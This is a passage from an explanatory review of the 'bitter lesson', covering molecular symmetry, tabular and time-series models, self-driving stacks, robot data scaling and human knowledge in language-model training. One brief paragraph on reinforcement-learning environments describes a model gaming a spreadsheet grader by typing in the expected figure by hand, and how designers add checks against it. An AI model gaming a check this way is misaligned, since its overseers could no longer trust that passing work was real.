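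These experiments were university-scale, and every network had to fit on one graphics processor. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not use a Transformer as the ordinary network because Transformers became unstable when enlarged for this task. A large, well-tuned Transformer might therefore do better than their baseline. No one has a theory that explains the exponents either. A molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates, and rotational symmetry accounts for only three of them, which seems too few to make such a difference.

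At the budgets tested, both studies contradict Sutton's advice to leave symmetries out. The likely reason is that rotational symmetry is exactly true, since the forces on a molecule always rotate with it. By contrast, a chess programmer's rule about king safety is only roughly right, so it eventually limits a program that relies on it. Rotational symmetry is also simple to state, unlike the contents of minds, which Sutton called "irredeemably complex".

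AlphaFold 3 shows that a model may not need a symmetry built in, even when that symmetry is exact. Most of its network works on relations between pairs of amino acids, which are the same whichever way the protein is facing. Orientation matters only in the last stage, so a design that handles it exactly is less useful here than in a network that works with positions and forces throughout.

### Decision trees and TabPFN

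Much of the data that businesses and hospitals use comes in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact about them. For years, boosted decision trees were the best way to make predictions from such tables, ahead of neural networks.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single columns, and boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by those before it. Suppose four flats sold for 200, 220, 380 and 400 thousand euros. The program starts by predicting the average, 300, for all of them. The first tree asks whether a flat is larger than 70 square metres. It subtracts 90 for the two small flats and adds 90 for the two large ones, giving 210, 210, 390 and 390. Each prediction is now off by 10. If the second and fourth flats have balconies, the next tree can ask about balconies and correct all four. (Real programs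 apply only part of each correction, to avoid fitting accidents in the data.)

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux investigated in 2022 why trees did so well. Tables often contain sharp thresholds and useless columns, and the neural networks of the time handled both badly. Many of those networks also learned equally well from the original columns and from mixtures of them, such as 0.6 × age + 0.8 × income. This is a kind of rotational symmetry, which helps with molecules but is a handicap with tables, because age and income mean something separately. When the researchers mixed the columns in this way, the trees lost their lead, so trees did well partly because they assume that individual columns matter.

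In 2022, Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced TabPFN, which changed how a network learns from a table. They wrote a program that generates millions of artificial tables from random rules of cause and effect, and trained a Transformer to fill in missing entries. Given a real table in which some answers are known, the network predicts the others without further training. According to Rezaee, it outperformed boosted trees on small datasets. It also matched systems that automatically try many models and settings, with a reported 230-fold saving in time. Later versions handle tables of up to 10,000 rows.

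TabPFN therefore replaced boosted trees on small tables with a new method. This method is close to what Sutton recommends, because the network learns a learning procedure. But people wrote the rules that generate the artificial tables, so human assumptions about what real tables look like are now built into the training data. Trees also remain competitive in many cases. Rezaee cites a comparison on 142 datasets in which models of this kind did best on small and medium tables whose new rows resembled the old ones. In other conditions, such as when the data changed over time, trees and other methods were as good or better.

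Ordinary language models have a narrower advantage on tables. Their training text covers topics such as blood pressure and house prices, so they can make sensible guesses from column names and a handful of examples. Boosted trees cost much less to run and overtake them as the number of examples grows. Some of the more impressive results have also proved less reliable than they first appeared. Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, reportedly beat both boosted trees and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points. A later study found that the test data overlapped with its training data, and that the same base model reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy after general training without tables.

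### Language models and time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as hourly electricity demand. Because language is also a sequence, researchers tried adapting pretrained language models to predict the next measurements instead of the next words. Tan and colleagues tested three such systems by ablation in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024). They removed the language model or replaced it with either a single attention layer or a single small Transformer block. They kept the rest of each system and retrained it.

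According to Rezaee's summary of the results, the versions without a language model did better in most comparisons across 13 datasets, and some needed only about a thousandth of the time to train and run. Starting the language model from random weights, without anything it had learned from text, did not make the forecasts worse. Shuffling the input measurements hardly changed the forecasts, so the systems made little use of the order that was supposed to make language models suitable.

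This is good evidence about those three systems, but not about every way of using language in a forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. A language model might still help when the relevant information is in words, such as news of a coming strike.

Models trained on large collections of time series, without any text, also forecast well. According to its paper, one of these models, TiRex, achieved the best results on a standard benchmark. It uses a descendant of the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced in language modelling, so success with text evidently doesn't show that a design is the best one for measurements.

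### Doing a computation or calling a tool

Rezaee's distinction between doing a computation and calling a tool also applies to tables. A language model takes over the prediction task from boosted trees if the system turns the rows into sentences and the model writes the answer itself, but not if the model writes a program that trains boosted trees to make the prediction.

Rezaee finds better evidence for language models as directors. MLE-STAR, a system that looks up existing machine-learning models and improves them through repeated experiments, won medals in 64% of the Kaggle competitions its developers tested it on. In another project, a group of agents cut the time needed to prepare inputs for a company's models from three weeks to one day. In both projects a language model took over work that data scientists used to do, but separate models still made the predictions.

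An independent check of how this single-author review selected its papers showed only moderate agreement (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and 40% of the 186 papers had no confirmed peer-reviewed publication. Rezaee also reports a result that goes against the review's main conclusion. MoLFormer, a Transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, outperformed networks built around the molecules' bonds on several tests. Smaller models of the same kind fail to capture rings and branches, so scale may have made up for the missing structure. Rezaee found no study that enlarged both a language model and a matching specialised model and measured whether the gap between them closes.

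## Robots and self-driving cars

Robots have much less training data than language models. They also have to act within a fraction of a second, and their mistakes can injure people. Self-driving cars have more data and a longer commercial record than other learning robots, so they provide the best evidence of which hand-built parts robots still need.

### The classical driving stack

For more than two decades, most engineers built self-driving software as a chain of separate programs, called a stack. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. The stack would work as follows:

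1. Perception turns measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right".
2. Tracking compares this list with earlier ones and calculates that the pedestrian is walking left at 1.5 metres per second.
3. Prediction estimates what the pedestrian will do next, perhaps with an 80% chance of walking on and a 20% chance of stepping back.
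4. Planning chooses a path and a speed. To stop 5 metres short of the pedestrian, the car has 25 metres, so it must brake at 10²/(2 × 25) = 2 metres per second per second.
5. Control turns the plan into brake pressure and a steering angle, and corrects both many times a second if the road slopes or the tyres slip.

A detailed map, made in advance, tells the planner where the lanes, signs and traffic lights are.

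Each stage can use only what the previous one passes on. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each object, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A vehicle's record might contain its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. If nobody had included which way a pedestrian was looking, the planner could not take it into account.

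An end-to-end network learns all the steps from camera images to driving path together. Training compares the path the network proposes from recorded images with the path the human driver took, and adjusts all the weights, including those used for perception. Training therefore also determines what information passes through the network. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes this way of training, not the network's layout. A system can keep separate modules and still learn end to end, as long as the modules exchange learned lists of numbers instead of hand-designed records.

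### What Tesla, Wayve and Waymo say they removed

Tesla claims to have removed the most hand-written code. Elon Musk said that version 11 of its Full Self-Driving software had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that", InsideEVs reported. He was referring to the code for driving decisions, not all the software in the car. Tesla's robotaxis also use eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

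In remarks quoted by qwagrox, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gives two main reasons for the change. Human values are easier to learn from data than to write as code, and nobody can say exactly what perception should pass on to prediction and planning. For example, a driver may have to choose between driving through a deep puddle and briefly moving into an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would need to specify how bad each option is, while a network can learn from what thousands of drivers did. Elluswamy concedes that separate modules may be easier to develop and debug at first.

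Recordings of human driving now supply the knowledge that was in Tesla's old code, but they also contain bad habits. In Musk's demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign without halting completely. Elluswamy said only 0.5% of human drivers stop fully. A network that copies typical drivers will therefore roll through stop signs illegally unless its developers select or reward examples of full stops.

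Wayve, a British company, also trains one large network for the whole driving task, though its diagram of the system includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could find no details of how this sub-system works. Wayve's chief executive claims the system can adapt to new cities and vehicles in weeks, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

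Waymo has also removed many hand-built parts. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company merged specialised modules, such as those for detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, into fewer, larger models. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with three main parts. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. A slower network, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this network can suggest another route even though the lane is clear. A third network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. Waymo trains all three together.

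However, Waymo kept the extra sensors, detailed maps, and a separate program that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, all of which Tesla says it doesn't need. The checker is partly learned, but people set the limits. The networks still produce an explicit list of objects, which engineers can inspect and the checker can use.

Waymo has also tested a single-model design. Its research system EMMA, built on Gemini, mapped camera images directly to driving paths, but it judged positions poorly and needed a lot of computation. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for safe driverless service at scale. Dolgov has a commercial interest in defending Waymo's design, but the company could have used either one and had a strong reason to choose whichever worked.

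### Which approach has worked so far

Waymo has by far the largest driverless service of the three. By September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 US cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, but nearly half of the miles it now drives there are without a passenger, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city add up to more than 3,600 cars (Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

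On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It had used Model Y cars for its earlier service. Tesla reported a total unsupervised distance of nearly 3.2 million km in its third-quarter results, according to the summary in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (Su, 2026). Wayve's cars in London still have a licensed driver at the wheel, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026).

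| Service | Vehicles | Miles without a human driver (company figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | More than 3,600 (press estimate) | Over 270 million by June 2026 |
| Tesla Robotaxi | About 1,000 (US regulator's estimate) | About 2 million by September 2026 |
| Wayve in London | Up to 15 (limit set by the city) | None in this service |

Only Waymo has driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The reduction was 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. The analysis is Waymo's own, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research behind a similar earlier figure has been peer-reviewed. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The distance is still too short to compare deaths, because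 American drivers cause only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

Human drivers would have about 0.4 serious crashes in 2 million miles at the rate implied by Waymo's figures, so Tesla's driverless record is still too short to show whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and both crashes with injuries involved test drivers, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

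Tesla says its supervised system has one ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues from federal data that crashes involving the system have risen faster than miles driven. Both comparisons measure the network together with a person who is supposed to step in when it makes a mistake.

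Waymo's approach, which combines large learned models with maps, extra sensors and a separate checker, has worked best so far. It's unclear how much each part contributes, because Waymo also has more than 15 years of experience and nobody has published an ablation in which the same cars drive with and without lidar, maps or the checker. Waymo's success is evidence against the claim that these parts hold a driving system back, but it doesn't prove that they are necessary.

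### Three ways to control a robot

Classical control of a robot arm relies on geometry and physics. To pick up a cup, a program first calculates the joint angles that put the hand in the right place, a step called inverse kinematics. A feedback controller then moves each joint to its angle. The most common kind, PID, sets the motor's torque to K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt, where e is the difference between the target angle and the current one, and engineers choose the three constants.

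Suppose a joint is 0.1 radians short of its target and closing the gap at 0.5 radians per second. With K_p = 50 and K_d = 2, the proportional term contributes 5 newton-metres and the derivative term subtracts 1, so that the joint slows down before it overshoots. The integral term builds up if an error persists, for instance because a heavy cup pulls the arm down.

Model predictive control uses equations for how the robot moves to plan the best series of actions over the next second or so, carries out only the first, and then plans again. This is search with a hand-written model of the world. It works well for the robot's own body, because engineers know its dimensions and weight, but less well for objects such as a crumpled towel, which nobody has good equations for.

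Reinforcement learning in simulation has taken over much of this work for walking robots. A simulated robot earns reward for moving as instructed without falling, and the program varies friction and adds random pushes so that the learned behaviour also works on real ground. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues used thousands of simulated copies on one graphics processor to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. The trained network has absorbed decisions about where and when to step. The physics model is now used in the simulator that produces the training data, and a simple feedback controller still turns the network's target joint angles into torques.

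Simulation has been less useful for handling objects. Goldberg (2025) explains in the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes across a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots that learn to handle objects in simulation therefore often fail with real ones.

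The newest approach uses vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and output a short series of movements. Google built RT-2 (2023) by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it to control robots using recordings of robots. Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the images and joint positions.

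### What more robot data achieves

Several experiments have measured how additional recordings affect performance. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained the same 5-billion-weight model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 20,000 hours of data, and compared the predicted movements with recordings not used in training. Each increase in data reduced the error. With the two smallest amounts, the error fell early in training but later rose, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. Larger models also did better, but increasing model size helped less than adding data.

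Better predictions of recorded movements don't guarantee that a robot will finish a task. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) measured success rates. They rose consistently as the training data, recorded from nine kinds of robot, grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. More data therefore seems to improve robot models as it does language models, at least over this range. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fitted a scaling law for a model of fixed size, and the law's predictions closely matched the errors measured at different amounts of data.

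A useful household robot also has to work in homes it was not trained in. The company Physical Intelligence tested this in 2025 with a model called π0.5, which it trained partly on recordings from about 100 homes. The robot did better in unfamiliar homes as the number of training homes increased. With about 100, it performed almost as well as a version also trained in the test home.

Knowledge from the web can reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. *ScaleVLA* (2026) turned a language and vision model with 552 billion weights into a robot controller and compared it with versions built on smaller models, using the same demonstrations. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the largest model's lead was greatest when demonstrations were scarce and generally narrowed as their number grew. On one group of tasks, it nearly reached its best performance with 25 demonstrations per task, but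 longer tasks continued to benefit from more. Simulations leave out much of what makes real objects difficult to handle, so these results are better evidence about how well the models understand scenes and instructions than about how well they handle objects.

*The Curse of Precision* (2026) makes a related distinction between breadth (coping with new places, objects and tasks) and depth (doing one task very precisely). It describes the two as largely independent. For example, a robot that can tidy a hundred kitchens may still be unable to fit a plug into a socket. The paper notes that most research on scaling robot data has aimed at breadth.

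### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 175 million tokens a year, so 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a large model, would take about 86,000 years. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which people had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

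Goldberg doubts that simulation or video can fill the gap soon. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but exact three-dimensional finger movements are very hard to recover from a flat image. He recommends "good old-fashioned engineering", by which he means combining learned models with methods such as inverse kinematics and feedback control, so that robots are reliable enough to sell now. Those robots then collect data as they work. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi has gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages.

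This argument is about timing, and Goldberg accepts that general methods will eventually win. It resembles the case for Deep Blue's hand-written chess knowledge in 1997, but the hybrid system also produces the data that may later make its hand-written parts unnecessary.

The argument is weak because it assumes that robots collect data at a constant rate. If they collected one year of data in the first year and twice as much in each following year, the total would pass 100,000 years in 17 years. Collection has grown quickly. Scale AI, a data company, gathered more than 100,000 hours (over 11 years) of robot data within a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was trained on a similar amount. Much of Xiaomi's data came from people using handheld grippers fitted with cameras. These grippers are cheaper than robots and record movements more exactly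 than ordinary video does.

Robots may also need less data than language models did, because they can start from what those models have learned. ScaleVLA's results and work on human video both support this. In December 2025, Simar Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence reported that adding videos of people to a robot's training data nearly doubled its performance in situations that appeared only in those videos. The videos helped only after the model had trained on enough varied robot data.

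Later results therefore support those who are scaling up about how fast robots can improve, and 100,000 years is a poor forecast. The results support Goldberg about what to sell in the meantime. Driving also shows that a huge amount of data may not be enough. Tesla had 1.74 million subscribers to supervised FSD in the third quarter of 2026. If each used it for an hour a day, they would produce about 200 years of driving daily and reach 100,000 years in under a year and a half. Yet Tesla's cars have driven less than a hundredth as far without a driver as Waymo's have.

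### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he pointed out that Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people doing tasks. But human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force.

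Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Video of the first attempt shows how her fingers moved, but not the pressures that guided them.

Speech and image recognition could learn from data because engineers already had good ways to record sound and pictures, but nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. Brooks also thinks that robots may be learning the wrong thing, since most learn to map their current sensor readings directly to an action. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

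Brooks has a commercial interest too, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. The match experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips. Touch may therefore matter more for speed and reliability than for whether a task is possible. However, she still had sensation in the rest of her hand, which most robots lack.

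A few laboratories do record touch. In one device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a person's finger movements control a robot hand mounted about 10 cm away, whose sensors record each contact. The touch datasets are still far smaller than the video collections. The results on larger datasets and new homes don't refute Brooks, because they mostly come from tasks such as tidying, for which vision and a simple grip are often enough. A better test would compare robots trained with and without touch data on tasks like lighting a match, and measure whether the gap closes as the amount of video increases.

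### The layers people still write

Even robots with large learned models usually keep hand-written motor control. A network might choose new target joint angles 50 times a second, while a feedback controller adjusts the torque 1,000 times a second. Large models are too slow to adjust torque that often. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow even for real-time driving decisions, so it pairs one with a faster network. The physics of a motor is also well known, and a controller of a few lines is easy to test, so training has little to improve.

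Safety limits are the other main layer. Industrial robots have fixed limits on speed and force, and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the program controlling the arm. The driver-assistance device sold by comma.ai uses an end-to-end network, but a separate processor checks the network's commands before they reach the car. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, defends such checks by saying that even the best models still hallucinate.

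Serious failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles, so a test car could drive for months without exposing a fatal flaw in its network. Engineers can directly check a limit written in code, and some traffic laws are exact and easy to state. In October 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began reviewing a petition which alleges, based on three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). NHTSA has not ruled on the allegation. A few lines of code could enforce that limit wherever the car's software identifies an active school zone.

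A written limit still depends on what the car perceives. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian, the car can't apply a rule against driving into pedestrians. Lidar and radar make Waymo's checker more useful because they can detect an obstacle that the cameras missed.

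## Human knowledge in training data and rewards

People wrote nearly all the text that language models first learn from, and developers add more human judgement in the later stages of training. Trillions of words were already available because people had written them for other reasons, whereas developers of robots have to record people doing tasks before a network can learn from them. Many researchers consider language models the clearest success of the bitter lesson because they use enormous amounts of compute and contain no hand-written grammar. Whether they confirm the lesson or are an exception to it depends on how one counts the human contribution and on whether that contribution can keep growing.

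### Where people put knowledge in

Before pretraining, developers decide which text to use and in what proportions. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on roughly 50% general text, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. It chose these proportions after training small models on different mixes.

Developers also discard much of the text they collect. In 2024, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face had a language model rate about 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier on the ratings and kept only the pages it scored 3 or higher, about 8% of the text. A model trained on these pages scored 37% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, while one trained on the unselected text scored 33%. Nobody had to read the pages, but human knowledge still entered through the instructions for rating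 them and the choice of tests for judging the result. Anna Rogers, in ICLR Blogposts, compares this kind of selection to the old practice of writing hundreds of language patterns by hand, except that developers now supply hundreds of examples of each pattern.

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers next train it on examples of good answers. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI had about 40 contractors write example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

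OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^-(r_A − r_B)), so people should prefer an answer that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well.

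Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. TypeSafe AI's *The Bitterest Lesson* (2026), by someone who worked on the project, concludes that choosing the right task matters more than data, data more than compute, and compute more than algorithms. It estimates that pretraining alone would not have beaten even a simple version of the small model until about "GPT-7". That is a long extrapolation, and the small model was also pretrained. But the raters' preference shows that a modest amount of human work can be worth more than a hundredfold increase in size when the larger model has learned a different task.

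Later projects collected many more ratings. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta stopped at 27,540 example answers but gathered over 1.4 million comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) instead replaced tens of thousands of human harmlessness ratings with the judgments of a language model following a short list of written principles.

Much of the newer work goes into practice environments for reinforcement learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build them, for example to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. An environment needs starting files, a task, a set of permitted actions and a grader. Suppose the task is to make a spreadsheet that calculates the repayments on a loan. A grader that checks only the final figure would also reward a model for typing the figure in by hand. A careful designer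 adds a check that an accountant would know to make, changing the interest rate to see whether the repayments change too, and so builds that knowledge into the reward.

Company finances give a rough idea of the scale. The French start-up OOAK, which sells real-world training data to AI labs, has reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue (Butcher, 2026, *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR*). Bespoke Labs, which builds environments for training and testing agents, raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato, which simulates workplaces, raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Meta paid far more in June 2025, about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, though the deal also brought Scale's chief executive to Meta. The industry still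 spends much more on data centres, which cost the largest technology companies hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Sutton discussed language models in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He grants that they use massive computation but calls them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Language models would then illustrate the bitter lesson in the same way as the hand-built methods in his 2019 examples, which general methods overtook.

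Sutton's first reason is that a model trained on text learns what a person would say, which is different from learning what will happen if it acts. His second is that ordinary conversation contains no signal of whether the model's reply was right, so the model can't test what it knows. In reinforcement learning, the reward provides that test. Finally, he thinks the world is far too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, but a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it.

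David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human ratings limit a system because raters can't reward a strategy whose value they don't see. They propose a research programme in which rewards come from the consequences of actions instead. People can still provide these rewards if they report an action's effect rather than judge the action beforehand. For example, someone who eats a cake can report how it tasted, while an expert who only reads the recipe has to guess.

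Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. For everyday goals, they suggest that a network could choose which measurements to reward. If a user wanted to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the combination when the user was dissatisfied. People would still influence the reward, but a little feedback from them could guide a lot of learning.

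In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. Its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, and its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of Sutton's 2025 talk, outlines the design, in which every part keeps learning, each weight has its own learned rate of change, and the agent sets itself subtasks based on features it has discovered. These are meta-methods in the sense of Sutton's 2019 essay, since people specify only how the agent forms ideas.

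Continual learning is difficult because training a network on new material often damages what it learned before. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units. He and colleagues at the University of Alberta published strong results for the algorithm in 2024, but mainly on a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Oak Lab is still in its earliest stages, so it has not yet shown that the approach can compete with language models.

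### Pretraining as a starting point

As a compromise, Patel proposed pretraining a model on human text and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always has been. He speculated that people get locked into the approach they started with. His 2019 essay gave the same sociological reason, which predicts how researchers will behave but not what a pretrained network can learn.

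Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, answers with Sutton's own favourite example. AlphaGo learned from human games first and was still superhuman. AlphaZero, which taught itself, was better but used much more compute. Patel concludes that human data stops helping much at sufficient scale, but does not do harm. He borrows the researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining text to fossil fuel, which is limited in supply but was needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

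A rough calculation shows why some starting point is needed. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and an untrained model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its chance of writing that answer is about 1 in 10^94, so it would almost never earn a reward. If pretraining raises the chance to 1 in 100, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success, and a method like DeepSeek's can begin to work. Even then, a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, as Patel notes, and an attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining provides something to learn from at every token.

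In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalls an early project there to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it earned rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now train such agents successfully on top of language models. This is good evidence for training the language model first, though computers and algorithms have also improved since then.

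Sutton points to animals, which learn without reading anything. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replies that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already prepared its brain. Repeating evolution is impractical, so Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a substitute that gives billions of weights a reasonable starting point. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, similarly argues that a system that discards inherited knowledge must use an enormous amount of compute to relearn it.

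Patel reasonably objected to the comparison because evolution seems to have given animals a way to learn, while pretraining gives a model a large stock of facts. Karpathy thinks pretraining provides both, and that the facts may even hold models back by making them rely too much on memory. He would like to find a way to remove much of the knowledge while keeping the problem-solving ability. If that worked, human text would have served as a temporary support, which is close to what Sutton ultimately wants.

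The two sides are closer than they sounded in the interview. Karpathy accepts that people shape language models at every stage and that no one has a single algorithm that just learns from the world. He calls the models "practically" in line with the bitter lesson, at least compared with what came before. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and their successors to follow Sutton's vision. Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of research and need not hold for the next 70.

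Sutton's claim that language models have no goal is the weakest part of his case. It describes pretraining fairly well, but most leading models also go through reinforcement learning with a definite reward. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that he draws distinctions that don't match what the models do. Sutton accepts that a model looking for a proof can have a goal, but he considers mathematics a special case because its consequences can be calculated, whereas what happens in the physical world has to be learned by observation.

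### Whose knowledge counts

Rogers rejects the "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need, because language models still have known faults such as making false statements. She responds to the "soft" reading by asking whose knowledge computation has outperformed. Sutton's essay is about researchers who build their understanding of a problem into a program. It does not cover knowledge that arrives in the training data, which Rogers calls a loophole. In her view, scaling made language models more dependent on such knowledge.

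She thinks the opening examples of chess and Go misled readers. A game program can generate as many positions as its compute allows, choose which kinds to practise, and use the rules to determine who won. People have to write text before a model can train on it, so developers must take what exists, and its quality depends on why the author wrote it. More compute therefore gives a chess program more data but doesn't produce more human-written text.

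A large collection of text also covers common patterns without anyone having to list them, which is why the method works so well. But developers don't know which rare patterns are missing, so they tend to fix failures one at a time as users find them.

One answer to Rogers is that most of the people who wrote the text were not trying to build a language model, and no researcher had to understand a subject for a model to learn it from their writing. A formula for king safety limits a chess program because someone fixed what counts as safe, whereas a billion web pages contain many conflicting opinions, and training determines how the model uses them. More compute makes this kind of human knowledge more useful, at least until the text runs out. The answer is weaker for ratings and practice environments. People make these for a particular model and purpose, so they resemble the hand-built parts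 that Sutton warned about.

Rogers concludes that progress will depend on people continuing to contribute, so they need credit and payment. She also wants better methods for tracing a model's output to its sources. The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026), in *Human-Pilled*, accepts the bitter lesson but also wants a market for expertise. His company's research agent at first agreed with a manager that an overworked team needed another employee. After consulting books the company had published, it instead recommended finding out why the team had so much repetitive work. O'Reilly says much of this knowledge was already in the model. This is one anecdote from a company that sells such material, but it suggests that people can add value by choosing which knowledge a model should apply.

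### Brooks's objection

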